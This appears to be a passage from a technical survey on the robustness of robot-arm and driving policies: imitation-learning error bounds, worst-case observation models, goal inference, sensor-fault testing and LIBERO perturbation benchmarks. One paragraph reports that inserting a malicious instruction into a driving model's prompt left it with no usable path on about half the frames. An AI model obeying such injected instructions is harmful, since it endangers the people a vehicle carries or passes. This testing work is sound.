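With open-ended language, an agent cannot list every possible question, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the best of a few sampled questions with the best of a few sampled actions. The agent may therefore act too soon if it fails to sample a good question. All these rules also need accurate probabilities. The theorem in *CATWAY* (2026) about when asking is optimal assumes that the robot's probabilities are the true ones. A robot that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will ask too rarely under any of these rules, which is one reason some researchers use conformal prediction to calibrate the set of options a robot considers.

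### How small errors compound in imitation learning

Many robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured on the states in the demonstrations, and the task has *T* steps. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make *T*ε of them on average. But a mistake can take the robot to a state the demonstrator never visited, such as one with the gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup, and the policy may then make mistakes much more often. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved for this case:

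*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

Here *J* is the total cost of a run, with each step's cost between 0 and 1, π is the learned policy and π\* is the demonstrator's. The bound contains *T*² because the first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps and can spoil up to *T* steps. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, *T*ε is 0.1 and *T*²ε is 10. If the first mistake spoils every step from then on, the robot spoils about five steps per run on average. That is about half the bound, but almost 50 times the average if each mistake spoiled only one step.

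Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learned policy controls the robot, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Training then starts again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The policy therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes, including how to bring the gripper back to the cup. The new bound is

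*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε

In this bound, ε is the error rate on the states the robot itself visits, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could correct the gripper's position within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. If the robot has spilled the tea, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is again quadratic in *T*. The new ε may also be higher than the old one, because the policy has to learn how to recover from mistakes as well as how to do the task. DAgger needs an expert throughout training, and its guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with *uT*.

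Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that plain imitation can also achieve a bound linear in *T* by training the policy with logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the demonstrated action a very low probability. The result requires a deterministic demonstrator, a single policy for all steps, and a policy class that includes the demonstrator's policy. Under those conditions, interactive correction cannot improve the guarantee without further assumptions. But a person who has looked behind the cups knows something the robot's camera does not show, so there may be no policy based on the robot's images that matches the demonstrations.

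Robot arms pose a further difficulty for imitation learning because their actions are continuous. A policy can copy an expert's chess move exactly, but its motor commands will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system naturally damps out disturbances. In their proof, the learner's data fit two possible physical systems, and a smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. Doing nothing would keep both stable but would imitate the expert poorly.

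The proof does not cover policies that output chunks of several actions, policies whose randomness varies with the state, or demonstrations that are spread widely enough. In a simulation of one such difficult system, ordinary imitation accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random motor commands eventually did better than all the learned policies, because their errors did not accumulate. Chunking helped in this simulation, but it also makes a robot act on out-of-date images.

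### Planning for the worst observation

A POMDP needs a probability for each sensor error, and designers may not have one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a worst-case model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Designers specify a set *B*(*s*) of observations that the robot might receive in state *s*, such as all positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. An imaginary adversary picks the most damaging one. The robot acts on that observation, but its action takes effect in the true state. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary always distorts a given state in the same way, so the distortion resembles a constant bias or a fixed smear more than random noise.

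A policy that is optimal with accurate observations can do very badly in this model. In an example with three states, the adversary makes the first two look like each other, and the normally optimal policy gets no reward. Choosing actions at random gets some reward, because the adversary cannot affect a policy that ignores its observations. The paper also proves that there may be no policy best from every starting state, so designers may have to accept worse performance in some states to avoid it in others.

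The loss from the worst distortion does have a limit:

loss ≤ 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · *R* · *D*

Here γ is the discount factor, *R* is the largest reward in a single step, and *D* is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities when a permitted observation replaces the true state. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is about 19,800. A policy can lose at most 100 in total, so the bound is informative only if *D* is below about 0.005. It is mainly useful for guiding training. Zhang and colleagues penalised policies for changing their actions when the observation changed slightly, and found this more reliable than simple adversarial training on distorted observations.

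Worst-case policies can be too cautious. If *B* includes an image in which the two cups appear swapped, the robot can learn nothing from looking, so it has to ask every time, at a cost of 1. If such a swap happens once in a thousand fetches, trusting the camera would cost only 0.01 on average. Excess caution is less of a concern when *B* contains only small errors. The policies that Zhang and colleagues trained in this way performed noticeably better than ordinary ones in several environments, even without an adversary. However, a small set does not protect against a smear that causes larger errors. Designers still have to decide whether to include an error in the set when they cannot estimate how likely it is.

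### Inferring what people want

A robot can treat a person's movements as evidence of their goal. A common way to do this is the Boltzmann model, in which people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(*a*) = exp( β*Q*(*a*) ) / Σ exp( β*Q*(*a*′) )

*Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* for the person's goal, and the sum runs over all available actions. If β is zero, the person acts at random. The higher β is, the more reliably they choose the best action.

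Suppose someone is equally likely to want the left or the right cup, and a step towards the cup they want is worth 1 more than a step towards the other. If the robot sees the hand move left, its belief that the person wants the left cup becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). This is 95% if the robot assumes a β of 3, but only 62% if it assumes 0.5.

A robot that assumes too high a β will be overconfident. If the person's true β is 0.5, perhaps because they are talking as they reach, 38% of their steps will go towards the cup they do not want. After one such step, a robot that assumes a β of 3 will be 95% sure of the wrong cup. If the true β is 3 and the robot assumes 0.5, it will need six steps in the same direction to become as confident as it should be after one.

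In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a robot infer β while watching a person walk. They interpreted β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person, rather than how rational the person is. The robot assigns probabilities to about ten values of β. When the model predicts a step well, higher values become more likely. A surprising step makes lower values more likely, which widens the area where the robot expects the person to be. Older observations gradually lose weight, so the robot can regain confidence in its model.

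They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, comparing inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. All three methods performed similarly when people walked straight to a known goal. When people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the robot with inferred β generally kept further away from them than either fixed version, and it reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal the robot did not know about, the robot with inferred β kept about as far from them as the fixed versions did but finished several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the robot, so the experiment does not show how they would have behaved around it.

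The planner combined this with a worst-case limit on how far the quadcopter could stray from its planned path. It rejected paths with more than a 1% chance of collision, but it counted only the risk at each path's most dangerous moment. Ten independent moments with a 1% risk each would give a total risk of nearly 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

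A later paper, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), also infers β, but the designer chooses its lower value. That value determines how wide a range of human actions the robot guards against when its predictions fail.

The person's goal may be missing from the robot's list of possible goals. A standard belief update compares only the listed goals, so it can become confident in one of them even if none is correct. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) addressed this by inferring the goal and β together. If β is low for every goal, none of them explains the person's behaviour well.

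In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included distance from a laptop but not distance from the person's body. When people tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct goal. When they tried to keep it away from themselves, the robot's confidence, β, was low for every goal, as intended. But with a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. Other demonstrations from that position went close to the laptop, and combining all 12 reduced the robot's confidence.

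A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy or that the task is hard to demonstrate. Most participants lowered the cup towards the table gradually, while the robot's model predicted that they would lower it at once, so a single demonstration left the robot uncertain even though its list included the correct goal. Detecting a missing goal also does not reveal what the person wants. When people physically corrected the arm for a reason outside its model, Bobu and colleagues could keep it from drawing a false conclusion from the correction, but it still did not learn what they wanted.

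### Applying the theory to large neural policies

The POMDP update assumes that someone has specified the possible states and the probability of each observation. A VLA need not represent either explicitly, and since most VLAs use only the current input, they cannot accumulate evidence from several observations. A separate component could maintain a belief and decide when to ask. Its probabilities would probably come from another neural network, and none of the theorems about asking shows that such a network is right nine times in ten when it assigns a probability of 90%.

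The guarantees for imitation learning are also hard to apply. The simplest bound from Foster and colleagues is proportional to *T* ln|Π| / *n*, where |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent and *n* is the number of demonstrations. Counting every setting of a network with seven billion 16-bit parameters makes ln|Π| about 78 billion, so the bound would be useful only with more than 78 billion demonstrations. Finer measures of complexity would give a lower number, but they would need to be estimated for the particular network. Chunking and diffusion avoid the conditions under which Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors grow exponentially, but this does not prove that errors stay small in a VLA that uses them. The error rates in these bounds also describe the observations used in training, so they do not apply if a camera lens gets dirty afterwards.

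To use the worst-case bound, an engineer would need to know the largest change in a policy's actions over every state and every permitted image. Testing can cover only a sample of these, so it may miss the largest change. The experiments on human goals used hand-written values of *Q*, such as walking distance or distance from a laptop. For "bring me the cup" in a shared kitchen, *Q* would also have to account for which cup the person prefers, how long they will wait and how close the robot's arm may come to them.

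## Driving tests with degraded sensors

Automated cars often combine cameras, lidar and radar because the three tend to fail in different conditions. A camera records visible light. Lidar emits laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points with known positions. Radar does much the same with radio waves about four millimetres long.

### How weather, light and dirt change the data

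Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, and stray light from the fog takes its place, so the car fades into grey. Lidar pulses have to cross the fog twice. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, approximate the loss as

*P*(*d*) = exp( −α*d* )

where *P* is the chance that a lidar point at distance *d* survives and α sets the severity. With α at 0.02 per metre, 82% of points survive at 10 metres, 37% at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect some pulses, which creates points where there is no object. Radar waves are far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through with little loss.

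The table draws mainly on the fault taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Low contrast, worst at a distance | Fewer distant points, false points nearby | Little effect |
| Rain and snow | Drops or flakes hide and distort parts of the image | Fewer points, some false ones | Little effect in the air, but water on the cover weakens the signal |
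| Low sun | Washed-out areas | Background noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Weak signal, more noise | No effect | No effect |
| Dirt on the sensor | A blurred or blocked patch | A gap in the field of view | Weaker signal |

A radar signal can bounce off several reflective surfaces before it returns, and the car then detects objects that do not exist.

Hardware also wears out. Camera pixels can get stuck dark or bright, and the laser from another car's lidar can destroy them. A lidar's laser dims with age, which shortens its range, and wear in a rotating scanner can narrow its view. A radar's amplifier can lose gain. Many of these faults develop slowly, so a sensor may degrade without obviously failing at any point.

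Software cannot always recover what a degraded sensor misses. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) shows a real image in which snow on the camera completely hides a stop sign. No processing of that image can recover the sign, so *PriorEye* also gives the planner stored street-level pictures of the route.

### From detecting objects to planning a path

ImageNet-C, published in 2019, added noise, blur and weather effects to photographs and measured how often image classifiers made mistakes. In 2023, RoboBEV applied this method to the cameras around a car, with lost frames and damaged cameras included, and Robo3D applied it to lidar. These benchmarks scored perception, such as how well a system detected objects in 3D. Missing an object doesn't always change what the car does, so newer tests score the planned path.

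Average path error can also understate the effect of losing cameras. The planner in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) normally uses six cameras and had an average path error of 0.59 metres on recorded drives. With only the front view, the error rose by just nine centimetres to 0.68 metres, probably because the view ahead and the car's recent motion are usually enough to predict where a driver will go next. But the share of planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.09% to 0.22%. With blank images, the path error was 2.76 metres.

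### Does a changed explanation mean a bad path?

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj of Nvidia (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters. It plans a path of 64 waypoints over the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short reason for it, such as keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips, first with the original images and then with eight perturbations, each applied to all cameras at once. In the table, mean error is the average distance from the path the car took in the recording, and noise levels are standard deviations.

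| Perturbation | Mean error (m) | Explanations changed | Deviation over 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | – | – |
| Noise 10 | 2.01 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise 30 | 2.07 | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise 50 | 2.16 | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise 70 | 2.30 | 52.7% | 70.6% |

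Continuing at the car's current velocity gives a mean error of 6.32 metres, so the model kept most of its advantage over this baseline even at the strongest noise. Errors grew most in clips with stop signals or a vehicle to follow, by up to 0.36 metres. The explanations were less stable than the paths. In one case, a reason about a vehicle directly ahead became a statement that nothing needed attention, with no hint of doubt.

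The last column shows deviation, which is how far each perturbed path is from the path the model planned from clean images. It averaged 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose treating a changed explanation as a warning of an unreliable path.

The figure of 21.8 metres is easy to misread, because deviation is a single norm over the whole path:

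*D* = √( Σₜ ‖*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ‖² )

Here *p* and *q* are the two paths, and the sum runs over all 64 waypoints. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives a root-mean-square distance of about 2.7 metres per waypoint for changed explanations and 0.5 metres for unchanged ones. The other results support this reading. The mean deviation over all perturbed runs was 10.2 metres, which cannot be an average distance per waypoint, because paths with mean errors of 2.0 and 2.1 metres can lie at most 4.1 metres apart on average.

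If a path drifts steadily from the original and has a deviation of 21.8 metres, it ends 4.7 metres away. That gap could put the car in another lane, or it could just mean that the car drives 0.7 metres a second slower. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count any deviation over 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but a steadily drifting path with a 5-metre deviation ends only 1.1 metres from the original.

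Noise can change a path without making it less accurate. At noise level 10, nearly a fifth of paths crossed the 5-metre threshold, but the mean error rose by one centimetre, not a statistically significant increase. On average, the new paths were about as close to the recorded path as the ones they replaced.

The researchers counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed, but they report that 98.9% of the changed explanations had a different action or object word. A measure of similarity in meaning correlated with deviation about as strongly as exact matching did, so the matching rule probably did not create the correlation.

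Random sampling is a bigger concern, because the model draws each word at random from its likely options. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, so the same image always gives the same text. But a little noise in the image shifts the probabilities slightly, and the same random number can then pick a different word. The rest of the sentence may then change, and perhaps the path as well. This could explain why 18.1% of explanations changed at a noise level that had no significant effect on error. It would also fit the finding that the link was strongest for mild perturbations. Changed explanations came with 12.8 times as much deviation at noise level 10, but only 2.7 times as much at level 70. Running the clean images with several different seeds would show how often explanations and paths change by chance, but the paper reports no such test.

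The smaller effects on mean error are also doubtful. In a second set of runs, the error was 1.97 metres at noise level 30 and 2.01 metres with clean images. The strongest noise raised the error in both sets. The second set also included runs that cut the model off after one token, before it could write an explanation. Across all conditions, the mean error was 2.06 metres with explanations and 2.33 metres without, so removing the explanation raised the error almost as much as the strongest noise did. Part of this increase may come from the cutoff itself, which makes the model work in an unusual way.

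Treating a changed explanation as an alarm caught 65% of deviations over 5 metres and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. This method needs a clean copy of the same image for comparison, which a car in fog does not have. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not tested this.

They also tried six standard image filters, none of which helped significantly. Filtering seemed to reduce large deviations and increase small ones, but regression to the mean would produce that pattern even if the filters did nothing.

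Because the test is open-loop, it also penalises caution. The car in the recording did not slow down for synthetic fog. A planner that drove one metre per second slower than the recorded car would have a mean error of about 3.3 metres, even if slowing down were the right response.

### Corrupted images and corrupted prompts

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, altered both the sensor data and the text that driving models receive. They used 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and simulated darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur at three severities. They changed the camera images and the lidar points together, except for darkness, which does not affect lidar. They also corrupted the prompt by changing characters, deleting words, adding a driver's commands, adding conversation from inside the car, or inserting a malicious instruction.

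Motion blur raised the path error of UniAD, a planner that takes no text, from 0.66 to 1.18 metres and its collision rate from 0.13% to 1.18%. RoboDriveVLM, the researchers' own language-based planner, uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. Its path error was 0.39 metres on clean data and at most 0.42 metres under every sensor corruption except darkness, where it reached 0.57 metres. The result in darkness is odd because the lidar and radar data were intact. Darkness raised the error of a camera-only version from 0.43 to 0.65 metres, so adding lidar and radar prevented little of the increase.

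Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based planners cope better with corrupted sensors, but this depends partly on their comparing each planner with its own results on clean images. In darkness, UniAD's collision rate was 269% of its rate on clean images, while the figure for OpenEMMA, a language-based planner, was 96%. OpenEMMA still collided more often in darkness, at a rate of 0.55% compared with 0.35% for UniAD. Its ratio was low because its collision rate was already high on clean images.

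Corrupted text could do more harm than corrupted images. Deleting words raised RoboDriveVLM's path error from 0.39 to 1.35 metres. Changing characters hardly affected RoboDriveVLM, but it raised the error of DriveVLM, another language-based planner, from 0.69 to 1.83 metres. DriveVLM reasons through several rounds of dialogue before it plans, and Liao and colleagues suggest that mistakes build up over those rounds.

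Sometimes a planner produced no usable path. After a malicious instruction, RoboDriveVLM failed in this way on 2,916 frames, just over half. Its average error on the remaining frames was 0.40 metres, which looks almost perfect. To include the failures, Liao and colleagues use the score

( corrupted error / clean error ) × ( 1 + invalid outputs / all outputs )

This gives RoboDriveVLM 151%, about the same as a planner that always produces a path but with a 50% larger error. Having no path every other frame is probably worse for a car than that larger error. Test-time adaptation reduced the invalid outputs to 32. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), it recovered 58% of the path accuracy that six planners lost in severe fog.

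### Tests in which mistakes have consequences

The driving results so far come from open-loop tests, in which errors cannot build up from one frame to the next. Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree even with clean sensors. In *Bridging Past and Future*, a version of the planner TCP had a larger open-loop path error than UniAD (1.70 metres against 0.73) but drove better in closed-loop simulation (a score of 59.9 against 45.8).

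NAVSIM-v2, the benchmark that Yeon and colleagues used, scores a planner on recorded images, then on synthetic images of the same scene from nearby positions. Even with no sensor damage added, one planner's lane-keeping score fell from 92.7 on the recorded images to 43.4 on the synthetic ones.

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop test in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car drove 36 routes with a fault in the camera, the lidar or both throughout. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. TransFuser, an established planner that uses both sensors, scored 32.1 with a corrupted camera, 36.4 with corrupted lidar and 24.5 with both. With the corrupted camera it still completed 85% of the route on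 average, so it lost most of its points to infractions. Low light and blur tended to send it off the road, while mud on the lens or a gap in the lidar's view led to collisions.

Adding a second, working sensor did not necessarily help. With a corrupted camera, a planner that used only the camera scored 18.4, and one that gave equal weight to the camera and an intact lidar scored 14.7, a difference within the variation between runs. Tao and colleagues built a planner that estimates how reliable each small region of the sensor data is and gives damaged regions less weight. It scored 42.6, 44.9 and 38.2 in the three conditions. Their main comparison has no scores for clean sensors, so it does not show how much performance each planner retained.

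Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems in a real car, a Volkswagen Passat. One steered directly from camera images, and the other used lidar to detect obstacles and plan a path around them. The researchers applied 72 perturbations to a recording, selected those that ran fast enough, and added them to the car's live sensor data as it drove at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars.

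Results on the recording were poor predictors of failures on the road. For the camera system, steering error on the recording had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, but none of the five worst perturbations on the recording was among the five worst on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, and two of the five worst perturbations were the same on the recording and on the road.

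The mismatch was large in some cases. Randomly thinning the lidar points removed a quarter of the detections on the recording, but the car finished its run even at the highest severity. Noise added only to points on other vehicles removed 6% of detections, yet the car failed at all three severities. The researchers saw vehicles briefly disappear from the detector's output and come back. Such gaps barely change an average over many frames, but they may be enough to cause planning errors. The study covers one car on one street, so the worst perturbations may be different for other cars and streets.

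### Faults that the usual tests leave out

Possenti and colleagues compared nine earlier surveys, benchmarks and testing frameworks. Only two, both surveys, cover radar, and neither provides software for injecting faults. Datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly contain bad weather, with few hardware, calibration or software faults. The driving tests above have some of the same gaps. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested only noise, lighting and fog. Liao and colleagues corrupted camera and lidar data but not radar data, so the one planner that used radar may look more robust than it is.

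Omitting calibration faults from driving tests is a serious gap, because a miscalibrated sensor can produce data that looks perfect. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, the image stays sharp, but an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from its true position. Lambertenghi and colleagues did include a misaligned lidar, and their car failed at every severity of misalignment, although the detector kept 84% of its detections on average.

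These gaps also matter for certification, because a manufacturer that tests only with synthetic weather has little evidence about the malfunctions that ISO 26262 covers.

Possenti and colleagues offer a toolkit of 94 fault simulations: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each fault has four severity levels and can come and go in bursts, as a loose connector might cause. The team shows how the faults alter recorded sensor data but has not yet measured how they affect a car's driving.

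### Synthetic and real weather

Synthetic fog lets a tester run the same scene with and without fog, which isn't possible with real fog. Any change in the planned path then comes from the fog or from random sampling. But the result also depends on which fog simulation is used. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied three versions of lidar fog to the same recording, and the detector kept 95%, 88% and 77% of its detections on average. A claim that a system is robust to fog therefore means little without the name of the simulation and the severity of the fog.

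Most simulations also omit how the effects of weather change over time. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added their perturbations to each frame independently, but a real raindrop can stay on the lens for many frames. Adding fog or rain to a recording also leaves the road dry and the other drivers' behaviour unchanged, so it cannot reproduce longer braking distances or sudden braking by the driver ahead. Fleet records are needed to measure how often poor visibility leads to crashes.

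The street tests allow a rough comparison with real conditions. The camera system finished its run with synthetic raindrops at the highest severity, but with real raindrops it failed in all three runs, after 35% to 61% of a somewhat longer route. Synthetic glare was a better guide to real performance, since the car failed in both synthetic and real glare.

The same simulations were still useful for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the camera system on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, then drove both versions three times in each of four conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. The retrained system completed all 12 runs, and the original completed one. Both had trained on the test street, so the result does not show that the retrained system would cope with rain anywhere else.

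## Simulated manipulation tests with changed cameras, hardware and goals

LIBERO, the simulated test for robot arms mentioned earlier, closely resembles its training data, because models usually train on demonstrations of the same tasks, seen from the same camera position. It has 40 tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the arm picks up a black bowl from different places, such as a drawer or a stove, and puts it on a plate. In the Object suite, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. The Goal suite includes tasks such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove, and most tasks in the Long suite combine two steps, as in "put both moka pots on the stove".

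The best models now succeed in 96% to 98% of attempts, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. A model can reach such a score by finding the bowl each time or by repeating a movement that worked in a nearly identical scene, and the score doesn't show which it did. Several groups have therefore rerun the same tasks under changed conditions.

### Seven changes to the same tasks

Fei and colleagues made seven kinds of change, with 500 variants of each in every suite. They moved the main camera up to twice as far away, swung it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turned it in place by up to 10 degrees. They also changed the arm's starting joint angles, the lighting, and the textures of the walls and table. They changed the layout by adding unfamiliar objects or moving the target. A language model reworded the instructions, so that a plate, for example, became a "flat surface used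 for holding food". The seventh kind, which they call sensor noise, consists of blur, fog and distortion rather than random pixel errors.

The table gives success rates in percent. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of continuous movements, and RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to it.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Blur, fog | Layout |
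|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| – without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| – trained on all suites at once | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
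| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 |

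Camera changes and new starting poses reduced performance the most. Fei and colleagues call their perturbations modest, which is fair for a two-degree camera rotation but not for moving the camera 75 degrees around the table.

A second camera on the wrist accounts for some of the differences between models. It is attached to the gripper, so moving the main camera does not change its view. After the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. But π0 also has a wrist camera, and its success rate fell to 15.8%.

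Fei and colleagues then replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was black, but three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts when only the main camera was. They infer that the wrist camera's close-up view, which lighting barely alters, keeps such models working when the light changes. The main table partly supports this. Removing the wrist camera increased OpenVLA-OFT's drop in success under changed light from 11 percentage points to 27, but OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, dropped 72.

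A model that works without its main camera may be relying on its wrist camera, or it may have learned where objects usually are. To investigate, Fei and colleagues tested the effects of adding objects to the table and moving the target separately. Extra objects made little difference to five of the models, but success dropped sharply when the target moved. They conclude that the models had learned positions rather than objects. That may be too strong, since a model can recognise a bowl in a new place and still fail because no demonstration included the movement needed to reach it.

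### Blank instructions and replaced goals

Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, a smaller drop than for any other change except new backgrounds. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by only 16 points. This may be because the model could interpret the new wording, or because its actions didn't depend on the original instructions either.

When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate hardly changed in the Object suite and fell sharply only in the Long suite. They then kept the Object suite's scenes but changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The tested models' success rates fell almost to zero. The arm usually carried out the original task, and in one run it picked up the soup when asked for butter.

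OpenVLA-OFT behaved like a model that recognises the scene and performs the movement that goes with it. It succeeded with odd wording or no instruction at all, but failed when the goal changed. If it had understood its instructions, it should have struggled without one and fetched the tomato sauce when asked. Training does little to make a model use the instruction if the scene already identifies the task. In a kitchen where the same two cups stand on the table whichever one the speaker wants, a model that relies on the scene would keep bringing the same cup.

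The scores stayed stable only partly because models ignored the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT clearly used its instructions in the Long suite, and the original OpenVLA's score fell by 50 points when only the instructions were reworded.

A similar pattern appears outside LIBERO. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) built 28 simulated tasks for one or two arms and tested policies on them under 19 perturbations, with 200 attempts per task and perturbation. They trained two policies on 100 demonstrations of each task: ACT, a small network that starts from scratch, and π0.5, a VLA that had already learned from web images and text. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered ACT's success by less than 1% but lowered the success of the two-armed π0.5 by 64%. The two-armed π0.5's success fell by 72% with no instruction, 88% with the instruction for a different task and 91% with random words.

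ACT looks far more robust by these numbers, but Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores the text. π0.5 may be behaving correctly when it fails to do the original task after receiving the instruction for another one. But it also did worse when the instruction was paraphrased, which is a real weakness because the meaning had not changed.

Unusual text can also disrupt a model that seems unaffected by ordinary text. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant clause to the otherwise unchanged instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's performance fell from 92.5% to 0.5%, and AVA-VLA's fell from 95.0% to 1.5%. The other five models kept about 60% to 73% of their original performance. The OpenVLA-OFT in this test was trained on all four suites at once, so it may depend on instructions more than a version trained on a single suite.

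### Newer models on the same perturbations

The six newer models that Wang and colleagues tested did much better than the ten earlier models. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, the last two in the table, also learn to predict video. The bottom row averages the older models' results on the same filtered set of tasks, except in the column without changes.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Blur, fog | Layout |
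|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 86.5 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 90.4 | 86.8 | 75.9 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 84.4 | 74.9 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 79.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 98.5 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 84.0 |
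| Average of these six | 97.4 | 58.3 | 60.4 | 95.4 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 80.0 |
| Average of the older ten | 90.6 | 26.1 | 26.6 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 49.1 | 58.5 |

Changed lighting now causes almost no drop in success in this test. Success with moved cameras and new starting poses has more than doubled, but these models still fail about two in five such attempts.

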